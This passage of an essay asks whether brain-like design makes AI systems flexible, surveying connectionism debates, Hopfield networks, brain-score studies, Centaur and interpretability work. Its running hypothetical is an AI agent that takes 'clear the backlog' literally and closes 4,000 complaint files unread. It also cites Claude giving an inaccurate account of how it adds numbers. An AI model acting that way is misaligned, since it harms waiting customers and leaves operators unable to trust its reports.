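In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter found it strange that AI researchers write long lists of strict rules to tell inflexible machines how to be flexible. He thought it could work with enough rules on enough levels, some for ordinary cases, others for revising those rules, and so on. At the bottom there would still be something that no rule could revise. In people, that level is the neurons. People can change what they are thinking about, but thinking can't change the principles by which their neurons work.

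In one of the book's dialogues, an anteater talks with a friend, an ant colony named Aunt Hillary. No single ant understands any of the conversation. The colony's side consists of the shifting trails and teams the ants form.

Aunt Hillary, the intelligent ant colony in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is fictional and so isn't evidence about real ants, but she helps show why a system made of stupid parts need not be stupid. Flexible parts don't guarantee a flexible system, either. Sensible clerks can close 4,000 complaints unread if office procedure requires it and none of them has the authority to stop.

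### Marr's cash register

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, gave researchers a way to keep such claims apart. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information:

- what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute (Marr called this the computational theory);
- how it represents its input and output, and which algorithm turns one into the other;
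- how physical hardware carries the algorithm out.

Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. The register adds prices because only addition satisfies all the rules that shoppers consider fair. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the till shouldn't affect the bill. Paying for goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning something should bring the money back. The register might represent prices in decimal digits, add from the right and carry, or it might use another notation and procedure. Either way, engineers can build it from metal gears or electronic circuits.

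The complaints agent's hardware is rigid whichever forecaster is right. The same processor could run a flexible agent or the one-rule tool without any change to its circuits, so its rigidity doesn't help us choose between the forecasts. Flexibility concerns how the agent interprets its instruction and the steps it takes to carry it out.

Even the algorithm of an LLM can be described in more than one way. A programmer can describe it as a fixed series of multiplications and additions. A manager may want a description of how an agent turned the instruction "clear the backlog" into 4,000 commands to close a file. Both descriptions are of the same arithmetic, but only the second would help forecast what the agent will do with a different instruction.

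### Reaching past the coffee mug

The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, offered an account of how rigid arithmetic could produce flexible interpretation. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked what makes people smarter than machines that are quicker and more precise. They answered that ordinary tasks require people to consider many pieces of information at once, any of which may be vague and any of which may prove decisive. Loosemore later based his Swarm Relaxation Intelligence on this idea.

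McClelland's own example was reaching for a small knob on his desk, near a coffee mug and his computer terminal. He hesitated because the knob looked impossible to reach, then reached anyway and found himself holding it with his hand upside down. The movement depended on the position of the mug, the shape of the knob and the way an arm bends. If he had ignored any of these, he would have hit something or missed the knob.

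Language works similarly. In "I saw the sheep grazing in the field", readers understand that the sheep are grazing. In "I saw the grand canyon flying to New York", they understand that the speaker is flying. The grammar of each sentence allows either reading, so people choose using what they know about sheep and canyons. They also need background knowledge to interpret an instruction like "Clear the backlog".

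In one kind of network that McClelland and his colleagues described, each unit stands for a hypothesis. Positive connections join hypotheses that support each other, and negative ones join hypotheses that conflict. The units raise or lower one another's activity until it settles. One of their networks recognizes four-letter words. When the researchers showed it the non-word YEAD with the second letter partly hidden, so that it could be an E or an F, the units for YEAR, BEAD, HEAD and other similar words became slightly active and strengthened the E. No similar word had an F in that position, so the network settled on E. It behaved as if it were following a rule of English spelling, although nobody had given it one.

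A second network stores facts about the members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Given the description "a Shark in his twenties", it retrieves Ken, the only member who fits. If a description contains a mistake, the correct man's unit responds less strongly, but usually still more strongly than any other man's. This is called graceful degradation. A simple index can fail altogether when one entry in the query is wrong.

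McClelland and colleagues wrote that an error in a description does no great harm unless it makes the description fit the wrong person better. They also hid the occupation of one gang member, Lance, and the network filled it in from other men who resembled him, but they pointed out that such a guess need not be correct.

### The objection from implementation

Two years later, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the connectionist case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They defended what they called the Classical view, in which thinking consists of operations on symbols that combine into larger structures, as words combine into sentences. They insisted that anyone arguing about the architecture of the mind has to say which level they mean. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, it was the level at which a system's states represent things in the world.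 They argued that much of what attracted people to networks belonged to the implementation, Marr's hardware level.

Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest checking whether a claim about the brain also holds for a VAX, a conventional computer of the time. The parallelism that impressed people in brains is also present in a VAX's circuits, where electrical activity runs through almost the entire machine at once. Like a brain, a VAX can fairly be described as a network whose elements change state when their input passes a threshold, yet it processes its symbols in the conventional way. We can therefore infer very little about how reasoning is organised from facts about neurons. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare those who expect the levels to match with the Roman poet Lucretius, who thought that hooks and eyes held atoms together.

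Fodor and Pylyshyn also deny that soft constraints belong only to networks. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists, often used probabilities to decide which rule to apply. A designer can also let several rules act at once and compete. Many symbolic programs did fail abruptly when a task didn't match their rules, but Fodor and Pylyshyn think these particular programs might not have been smart enough. They add that some networks failed just as badly when given incomplete information.

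Fodor and Pylyshyn's main positive argument starts from the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A symbolic system explains this easily, because the two sentences have the same parts. A network with one unit for each whole thought might have the first thought without the second, and Fodor and Pylyshyn saw nothing in connectionism to rule out such a mind.

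This weakens the step from soft constraints to a brain-like design, though it doesn't show that networks are rigid. It also counts against expecting a system to be flexible just because it is a neural network. As Fodor and Pylyshyn note, leading connectionists accepted that any computing machine can be built from simple threshold units. An engineer could therefore build the one-rule complaints tool entirely from artificial neurons, and it would still close every file without reading it.

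Soon after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, McClelland wrote in *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?* that one can see the successes of neural networks as refutations of Fodor and Pylyshyn. His example was machine translation, where networks do well without the systems of rules that they considered central to language. This is strong evidence that engineers don't have to build symbolic rules in. It is weaker evidence about what a trained network does inside, since training might have produced something that works much like a set of symbols, so the warning about levels applies to today's LLMs as much as it did to the networks of 1988.

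### Rules that are only roughly true

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the computer scientist Paul Smolensky disagrees that networks merely implement symbolic programs. He begins with the difference between a novice and an expert. A physics student who consciously applies a textbook formula is following a rule, and a symbolic program is a good model of what she does. An expert who sees the answer at once is instead doing what Smolensky calls intuitive processing. In his view, most skilled behaviour is of this kind.

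Smolensky's central hypothesis is that a complete and precise account of intuition usually exists only at the level of the network's units, each of which stands for something finer than an everyday concept. He expects descriptions that use everyday concepts to be vague, incomplete or approximate. Many soft constraints among the units can still produce behaviour that appears to follow hard rules at the level of everyday concepts. If a network only implemented a symbolic program, that program would describe its behaviour exactly, but Smolensky expects no such program to exist.

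This is a hypothesis about minds that Smolensky didn't claim to have proved. He wrote that it was far from clear whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level thought, and he expected any substantial test to be at least a decade away.

If he is right about systems like the complaints agent, a forecaster should be cautious about rules inferred from behaviour. If the agent takes 50 instructions literally, the balance of constraints may have happened to favour the literal reading each time, and a different constraint may outweigh the others on the next instruction. An observer therefore can't safely conclude that the agent always takes instructions literally. Nor would 50 sensible interpretations show that it always interprets instructions sensibly.

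Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, considered both symbolic and connectionist systems inflexible and thought that neither approach could succeed alone. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he complained that symbolic systems could not cope with exceptions or use approximate knowledge. He thought connectionist networks recognised patterns well but reasoned badly, largely because they lacked adequate short-term memory.

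Minsky wanted to combine symbolic and connectionist systems. He suggested that when people hear "Mary gave Jack the book", they picture the scene, recall how giving usually goes and guess at Mary's and Jack's motives. Each of these can help when another fails, provided that something in the system detects the failure and switches to another. A system with only one way of representing a problem cannot recover when that way fails. On this view, flexibility comes from how the whole system is organised, so forecasters learn little from whether its parts are symbols or units.

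Minsky's verdict on networks now looks wrong, since LLMs help mathematicians with proofs, but he may have been closer to right about why the networks of 1990 fell short. An LLM can write out its intermediate steps and read them back as further input, which gives it a kind of short-term memory that those networks lacked. The complaints agent is also partly the mixture Minsky asked for, because a network chooses the commands while conventional software executes them and stores the files. A forecast about the agent has to cover both the network and the software. For example, if the records system refused to close any file that nobody had opened, the agent could not close all 4,000 at once, however literally the network interpreted its instructions.

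### Five units worked by hand

A network small enough to calculate on paper shows how a rigid rule can repair a mistake, and also how it can make one worse. The physicist John Hopfield described networks of this type in 1982. This one has five units, each of which is either +1 or −1. To connect it with the complaints, let +1 mean "yes" and −1 mean "no", and let the units stand for these judgments:

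1. The customers still need answers.
2. The agent should read each file.
3. An empty list is good enough.
4. The agent may close files unread.
5. The agent should reopen a file if somebody objects.

The labels are only for illustration. The sensible interpretation is yes, yes, no, no, yes, so the pattern to store is (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1).

Storing it means setting the weight of the connection between every two units to the product of their values. Units 1 and 2 have the same value, so their weight is +1. Units 1 and 3 have opposite values, so theirs is −1. No unit connects to itself. Each weight is a soft constraint that favours states in which the two units agree (if it is positive) or differ (if it is negative).

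The energy E measures how badly a state violates the constraints. With sᵢ for the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ for the weight between units i and j,

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ

where the sum takes each of the ten pairs once. A satisfied pair contributes −1 and a violated pair contributes +1. The stored pattern satisfies all ten, so its energy is −10.

The update rule never changes. Take the units in order from 1 to 5, and for each one add up the values of the other four, multiplied by their weights:

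hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ × sⱼ

Each unit becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive, becomes −1 if hᵢ is negative, and keeps its value if hᵢ is zero. This repeats through the list until a full pass changes no units.

Now suppose that the agent has one judgment wrong and thinks an empty list is good enough. The state is (+1, +1, +1, −1, +1). The four pairs that include unit 3 are violated and the other six are satisfied, so the energy is 4 − 6 = −2. Units 1 and 2 each receive +2 and stay at +1. Unit 3 receives

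h₃ = (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = −4

and switches to −1. The network is back at the stored pattern, with an energy of −10, and further updates leave it there. A fixed rule has corrected an error although nobody wrote an instruction for that particular error. "It only follows rules" is true of this network, but it doesn't show that the network can't recover from a mistake.

With the first three judgments wrong, the state is (−1, −1, +1, −1, +1). Four pairs are satisfied and six are violated, so the energy is +2. Units 1, 2 and 3 each receive an input of zero, so they keep their wrong values. Unit 4 was right, but it receives +2 and switches to +1, which lowers the energy to −2. Unit 5 was also right, but it receives −4 and switches to −1. The network has settled on (−1, −1, +1, +1, −1), the opposite of the stored pattern. Under the labels, this state means that the customers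 need no answers, the agent shouldn't read the files, an empty list is good enough, closing files unread is fine, and objections are no reason to reopen them.

The energy of this state is also −10. Every pair that agreed in the stored pattern still agrees, and every pair that differed still differs, so all ten constraints are satisfied. Nothing went wrong with the settling. When a unit changes, the energy changes by

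ΔE = −(new value − old value) × hᵢ

The new value always has the same sign as hᵢ, so a change can only lower the energy. Every change lowered the network's energy, as when it repaired the single error, but this time the network arrived at a perfectly coherent misreading.

The same calculation covers all 32 possible starting states:

| Wrong units at the start | Number of such states | Energy at the start | Where the network settles |
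|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −10 | stored pattern |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | stored pattern |
| 2 | 10 | +2 | stored pattern |
| 3 | 10 | +2 | exact opposite |
| 4 | 5 | −2 | exact opposite |
| 5 | 1 | −10 | exact opposite |

The network has the same energy whether it starts with two errors or three, but it ends in opposite states. The energy measures how well the judgments fit together, not whether they are right. Nor can we tell from the weights whether the judgments are right. Storing the literal-minded interpretation on purpose would give the same ten weights, because reversing both members of a pair leaves their product unchanged. As with Yudkowsky's tank-spotting network, only someone who knows what the makers wanted can say which interpretation is the error.

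### An objection before and after settling

A Hopfield network can also take input from outside, so we can add the operators' message that customers are still waiting. Suppose the message adds +3 to unit 1's input and arrives while the network is in the state with three errors. Unit 1 now receives 0 + 3 and switches to +1. Unit 2 then receives +2 and switches too. Unit 3 then receives −4 and also switches, so a message that challenged one judgment has led the network to correct all three errors.

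If the same message arrives the next morning, after the network has settled on the opposite pattern, unit 1 receives −4 from the other units. The message adds 3, which leaves −1, so it has no effect. A stronger message, worth +5, switches unit 1, but the other four units support one another enough to stay as they are. The agent then accepts that the customers need answers but still closes their files unread. The operators would have to correct three of the five judgments before the network corrected the other two by itself.

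## Checking that the resemblance to the brain is real

The five-unit network corrected a single mistake because its other judgments outweighed it. People and LLMs may both do something similar on a much larger scale when they interpret "clear the backlog", but a worked example can't show that they do. Researchers have therefore compared real networks with real brains. Some compare the activity inside them, some compare behaviour, and others examine a network's internal parts to find the mechanism that produces its answers. The strongest claims of resemblance have come from comparisons of activity.

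### Fitting a language model to brain recordings

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 43 language models could predict people's brain activity. It used three existing sets of recordings. In the first, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of how active each small cube of brain tissue (a voxel) is. In the second, people with electrodes on the surface of their brains read sentences word by word. In the third, people listened to five-minute stories in a scanner.

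For the passages, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. For every sentence, the researchers had a number for how strongly each voxel responded.
2. They gave the model the same sentences and recorded the output of every unit in one of its layers (a layer is a group of units that work at the same stage). In GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, a layer has 1,600 outputs.
3. Using most of the sentences, they looked for the weighted sum of those outputs that came closest to the voxel's response.
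4. They used the same weighted sum to predict the voxel's response to the remaining sentences, and calculated the correlation r between predictions and recordings.
5. They divided r by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach with such noisy recordings.
6. They averaged over voxels and participants and reported the result for the model's best layer.

With x₁ to x₁₆₀₀ for the outputs of the layer, the weighted sum is

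predicted response = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆₀₀x₁₆₀₀

The fitting sets only the numbers b, which differ from voxel to voxel. It leaves the language model as it was. The final measure is

brain score = r / noise ceiling

The ceiling exists because someone who reads the same sentence twice will produce a different scan each time, and no model can predict the random part. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated it from how well other participants' recordings predict one participant's. They got 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the electrodes and 0.20 for the stories. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.24 with the passage recordings therefore scores 0.24 / 0.32, or 75%.

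GPT2-XL's brain score was close to 100% on the passages and the single sentences, and 32% on the stories. Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores. Even an untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51%. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is probably optimised for prediction, and that AI engineers seemed to be converging on designs that capture something important about that system.

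A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings, since 0.32² is about 0.10. The rest counts as noise, including any real activity that differs from one person to the next, so a score of 100% doesn't mean the model explains nearly everything the brain does with a sentence.

### A baseline without words

A more serious problem was that the researchers assigned sentences to fitting and testing at random, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test data while the first and third were in the fitting data. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring scans are alike whatever the sentences mean. A model can then do well just by representing neighbouring sentences similarly.

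Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a baseline that only gives each passage its own pattern and makes neighbouring sentences within the passage similar. It contains no words, so it is not a model of language. Under the random division, it predicted the passage recordings better than GPT2-XL did.

They then held out whole passages, which removes this advantage. GPT2-XL now explained a little over 3% of the variation in the recordings. To find out what that 3% consisted of, they asked how much of it simpler features could explain. With R² for the share of variation that a set of features explains,

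share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of simple features) / R² of the LLM

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the LLM explains 3% of the variation, the simple features explain 2.5%, and both together explain 3.1%. The LLM adds 0.6 points to the simple features' 2.5, so the simple features account for 1 − 0.6/3, or 80%, of the variation the LLM explains.

In the passage recordings, three simple features accounted for 81% of GPT2-XL's success in one experiment and 90% in the other. The features were the sentence's length, its position in the passage, and a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. These lists capture something about what words mean, but "mouse" has the same numbers whether it means the animal or the computer device.

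Length and position accounted for practically everything the untrained network had predicted, and so for its apparent resemblance to the brain. Feghhi and colleagues explain how random weights could carry this information. The units apply a function that makes their outputs positive on average, and the researchers add these outputs up over all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences produce larger totals. The network also attaches numbers to each word to mark its position.

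Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They report that when whole passages, sentences or stories are held out, models that take context into account and are better at predicting the next word are no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity. On the passages, the layers that did best under the random division did worst when whole passages were held out.

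Some resemblance remains despite these results. Models that take context into account still predicted the recordings better than fixed word lists, and on the passages GPT2-XL beat the simple features in some versions of the analysis. The effect of a word's position in a sentence may also be interesting in itself, because activity at many electrodes builds up as people put a sentence's meaning together. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three sets of recordings, and note that studies with longer stories and more participants often find that models that are better at predicting the next word also fit brain recordings better.

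### Newer recordings and older objections

Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found evidence for a closer resemblance in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). They used the language model GPT-2 to model people's brain signals before and after they heard each word of a text. GPT-2's confidence in its prediction helped to model the signals before the word, and how improbable it had rated the actual word helped to model the signals afterwards. Word representations that depended on context also modelled the signals better than fixed ones.

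*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that LLMs predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in people listening to stories, whether in Mandarin, English or French. But neither a measure of surprise nor a measure of how far the model had compressed its information identified the layers that best fitted brain activity. The study concludes that the fit is more robust than people had thought but less informative about shared computation. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the match is particular to human language. If so, it would be risky to assume that it extends to how an agent plans or checks its work.

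Vision researchers had already had a similar dispute. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that good predictions on ordinary images can't show which features a network uses, because the features occur together in those images. A photograph of a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had separated the two in 2019 with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually see a cat, while standard image-recognition networks of the time tended to answer "elephant". A network that depends on texture could still predict activity in a brain area that depends on shape, as long as the test images don't separate shape from texture.

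The same difficulty affects the language recordings. GPT2-XL's activity might match the brain's response to "backlog" because both reflect the word's meaning, but that wouldn't show how either responds to "clear the backlog" when the phrase has two readings. To find out, researchers would have to record people and models in contexts that make different readings sensible.

### Eleven thousand networks in a small arena

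Perhaps training on a task that brains perform pushes a network towards the brain's solution anyway. Research on grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of where they are, seemed to support this idea. As a rat explores a room, each cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Several groups trained networks to estimate position from speed and direction of movement, a task called path integration, and reported that units resembling grid cells had appeared.

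In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test how reliably grid cells emerge. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, and they counted a network as a possible success if even one unit passed a lenient test. Most of the networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 cm in a square arena 2.2 m wide, but few developed anything like a grid cell.

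Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the kind of output they were trained to produce. Networks trained to report coordinates developed none, and neither did networks whose outputs each had to peak at one place and fade away around it. Grid-like units appeared when each output also had to dip below its resting level in a ring around the peak, and the trainers chose the sizes carefully. These outputs were supposed to represent place cells, another type of neuron, but real place cells have no such ring. In one set of 1,086 runs, a single network did better than the reference networks, and two others that differed from it only in their random starting point did not.

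The 2026 review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* is more favorable to path integration. It describes networks from several groups that produce triangular patterns when trained to encode position efficiently. These patterns point in different directions, and adding path integration aligns them as they are in animals. But none of these networks had shown the mechanism of the older hand-built models, in which cells that respond to both position and movement shift the pattern along. The review differs from Schaeffer and colleagues on how special the training conditions must be, though both treat the choice of conditions as important.

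Thousands of networks solved the same problem as the rat in a different way, so a forecaster can't infer that an AGI will check its plans as people do just because developers trained it on work that people do. When a network does resemble the brain, it is worth asking how many networks the researchers tried and whether they chose the settings to produce the resemblance.

### A workspace in a language model

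Brain scores compare activity but don't identify its function. A resemblance in function would be more useful to the brain analogy. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a resemblance of this kind between structures in a language model and a global workspace.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness. The brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces or planning movements, and most of their results are not shared. Information competes to enter a shared workspace, which holds a small amount at a time and makes it available to all the processes. For example, someone who notices smoke can name it, remember where the exit is and stop eating, even though different parts of the brain do these things.

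A workspace would plausibly help the complaints agent to be flexible. The fact that customers are still waiting could then affect how the agent interprets the instruction, plans the commands and writes the reply. If that fact reached only the part that writes replies, the agent might apologise while it went on closing files.

Finding a workspace doesn't show that the agent will behave well, because a workspace can distribute a bad plan as efficiently as a good one. It also doesn't show that the model detects its own errors or that an objection can change its goals. To match global workspace theory, the model must have a limited space for which information competes. Sharing information isn't enough, because every layer in a transformer, the usual LLM design, already reads and adds to a running list of numbers. A workspace in one language model is also weak evidence about an AGI with a different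 design.

The finding doesn't show that the model is conscious, either. Jean-Pierre Changeux, who helped develop a version of the workspace theory in terms of neurons, co-wrote *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024). The three don't rule out some form of artificial consciousness, but they want anyone who claims it to specify which type or level they mean and how it differs from the human kind. The forecast doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious, because a conscious agent could still misread "clear".

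### Centaur and ten million choices

Researchers can also compare a model's behaviour with people's, without examining brain activity. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out 160 psychological experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, as text containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur.

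A model's score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. On participants whose data the researchers had held back, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for the particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Converted back into a typical probability with e^(−score), these scores mean that Centaur gave about 64% to the choice people made, the psychologists' models 57% and plain Llama 56%.

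Binz and colleagues also changed the tasks. They replaced the spaceships in one experiment's story with magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, and tried logical reasoning problems unlike anything in the training data. Centaur still predicted people's behavior better than the alternatives. Its internal activity had also become a better predictor of fMRI recordings, though the objections about brain scores apply to this evidence.

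Bowers and others replied that Centaur does things no person could do. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could recall as many as 256. They also got it to produce reaction times of one millisecond. So a model can predict people's choices in ordinary experiments without sharing the limits that help produce those choices.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), raised a problem closer to the case of the complaints agent. They replaced the instructions in several experiments with an order to always give the same letter, which a person who understood it would follow. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, and did so better than the psychologists' models. It did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent, but it seems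 to have relied heavily on other patterns in the text.

A defender could reply that Centaur was trained to predict the people in those experiments and was never rewarded for obeying new orders. That is fair, and it limits what a forecaster can learn from Centaur. A model's correct prediction that "most employees would reopen the files" demonstrates knowledge about employees, but it doesn't show whether a system built on that model would reopen the files itself. None of Centaur's main findings concern a worker whose boss objects to the result.

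### Addition by going round in circles

To learn how a system gets an answer, someone has to examine the steps it takes. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They had trained it on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12. Its training did not include a method for adding, and it learned one based on trigonometry.

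An ordinary 12-hour clock is enough to show the idea. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes an angle A of 270° and 5 becomes an angle B of 150°. The method represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

cos A = 0, sin A = −1

cos B = −0.87, sin B = 0.5

It then uses two identities from school trigonometry to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

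sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

These belong to an angle of 60°, which is two o'clock. The last step scores every possible answer and selects the one with the highest score. A candidate answer at angle C gets a score of cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock.

On a single clock face with 113 hours, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore used five clocks, each of which moves its hand by a different amount for one step of the count. On one clock, a step moves the hand 14/113 of the way round, and an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. On another, a step moves the hand 35/113 of the way round, and the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Only the right answer scores well on all five clocks, so it has the highest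 total when the network adds up the scores. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation and checking that performance changed as predicted.

Schools don't teach this method of addition. If the researchers had seen only the network's answers, they could not have told whether it used this method or, as a child might, counted forward and subtracted 113 whenever it reached 113.

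### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An LLM is much harder to analyze. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answers particular questions. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, traced how its features influenced one another, and then altered some features in the original model to check whether the output changed as expected. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

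When Claude adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, somewhere in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Claude's explanation described a good way to do the sum, but it wasn't how Claude had done it. Claude had presumably learned the explanation from text in which people explain addition, and had learned to add separately. The model also used the part that combines a 6 and a 9 in other places, such as when it worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. This is some evidence of flexibility, because that task doesn't look like a sum.

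People also give mistaken explanations of what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. So a forecaster using a brain analogy might have predicted that Claude's account of itself would be unreliable, but not that there would be two paths, unless the forecaster already knew what to look for.

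The complaints agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of what happened. Even if it tells the operators that it misread "clear" and now understands, they still have to check which process led it to close the files.

### What a good prediction proves

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin put the underlying problem in logical form in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). Researchers often reason roughly like this:

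1. If the model works as the brain does, it will predict the brain's activity.
2. The model predicts the brain's activity.
3. So the model works as the brain does.

Even accurate predictions of brain activity can't establish that a model shares the brain's mechanism, because a model that works differently may predict the activity too. A quartz clock predicts where the shadow will fall on a sundial, though it contains nothing like the sun.

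It can still be evidence of one. How strong the evidence is depends on how surprising the prediction would be if the mechanisms were different:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | same mechanism) / P(result | different mechanism)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an LLM and the brain share the mechanism she cares about, and that an LLM with this mechanism has a 90% chance of getting a high brain score. If models with other mechanisms got high scores only 10% of the time, a high score should raise her probability from 20% to 69%. But if they got high scores 80% of the time, it should rise only to 22%. The wordless baseline and the sentence lengths matter because they suggest that the second case is closer to the truth.

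Changing a system and observing the result is usually more informative than collecting more correlations. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends artificial networks for this purpose because researchers can observe every unit and alter any connection. She cites work in which a common method for comparing networks' internal activity was sensitive to features unrelated to what the networks did. An analysis of how their activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

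Farisco and colleagues discuss the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that functional similarity comes in degrees, depending on how finely one describes the systems. Claude and a schoolchild add numbers the same way if the description says only that both add the last digits and combine the result with something else. A finer description would show that only the child carries a 1. That difference doesn't matter for a forecast about complaints, which instead requires an LLM and a brain to share the steps that apply context to an instruction and turn an objection into a new plan. None of these studies has shown that they do.

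### Backpropagation, frozen weights and copies

Engineers who doubt the comparison often start with the differences between biological neurons and artificial units. A biological neuron sends brief pulses, and hormones and other chemicals change how it responds. Artificial units also lack a second set of inputs that Farisco and colleagues describe in a common type of neuron in the cortex. The first set carries the information that the cell passes on, and the second can amplify that information when the context makes it useful.

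In *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Čevora (2019) argues that many such differences matter less than they seem to. A brain cell's firing rate is continuous, much like a unit's output, and several artificial units can do the work of one complicated neuron. Enough units can approximate any function, including whatever neurons compute. But polynomials can too, so this ability doesn't show that a network resembles the brain. Training also may not find the weights needed. Čevora attributes the existing similarities to engineers' design choices.

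LLMs can already amplify information based on context. For each word, the network calculates how much to draw on each earlier word. So the two-input neuron is a real difference between brains and LLMs, but it may have little effect on flexibility.

Another common objection concerns backpropagation, the standard training method. It works backwards from an error at the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed, which gives the term ∂J/∂w in the training rule. Ordinary neurons don't send signals backwards along the same connection. Čevora replies that brains have plenty of feedback connections that could carry the error signals instead, but he wrote in 2019 that nobody had convincingly shown a brain using them this way.

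This has little direct bearing on flexibility. Two networks with the same weights will process the complaints identically, even if one was trained by backpropagation and the other by a method copied from the brain. The training method matters indirectly, because it affects which of many possible solutions a network learns, as the choice of output did for the grid cells.

The amount of training material probably matters more. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) estimate that a child encounters at most about ten million words or word fragments a year. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, which would take a child 30,000 years. They compare learning about human language from LLMs to learning how birds fly from aeroplanes. They also warn that networks tend to pick up accidental clues in a test. An agent might handle an objection as sensibly as an employee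 would because its training contained thousands like it. The difference would appear only when something unusual happened, because an employee can often handle an objection she has never met.

Most deployed LLMs also keep their weights frozen while people use them. This clearly affects flexibility, but the operators' message can still change what the agent does next, because it becomes part of the text that the network takes as input. The correction is lost when that text is gone, unless someone has stored it or trained the model on it. If nobody has, the agent might close another 4,000 files on Monday, whereas the employee who closed the files will probably still remember the incident next year.

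A company can run fifty copies of the complaints agent with identical weights, which has no counterpart in people. If one copy misreads "clear", the others are likely to misread it too, so having them review one another's work helps less than asking fifty colleagues with different upbringings. The formula that reduced Loosemore's seven billion people to roughly one case also applies here. If ρ is 0.9, fifty copies are worth about 1.1 independent reviewers.

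Unlike a brain, an AI agent can be copied, so once developers have corrected the weights, every copy can have the correction the same day. Testers can also restart the agent from the same state as often as they like, changing one word of the operators' objection each time. A human employee would remember the first attempt and become suspicious.

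## Measuring flexibility instead of inferring it

Loosemore's forecast requires systems that notice their own errors and change course sensibly. Testers can check for this ability by making a plan go wrong and watching what the system does, so they don't have to infer it from a network's likeness to a brain. But they have to design the test carefully, or a rigid system may pass it by luck.

### Changing the problem

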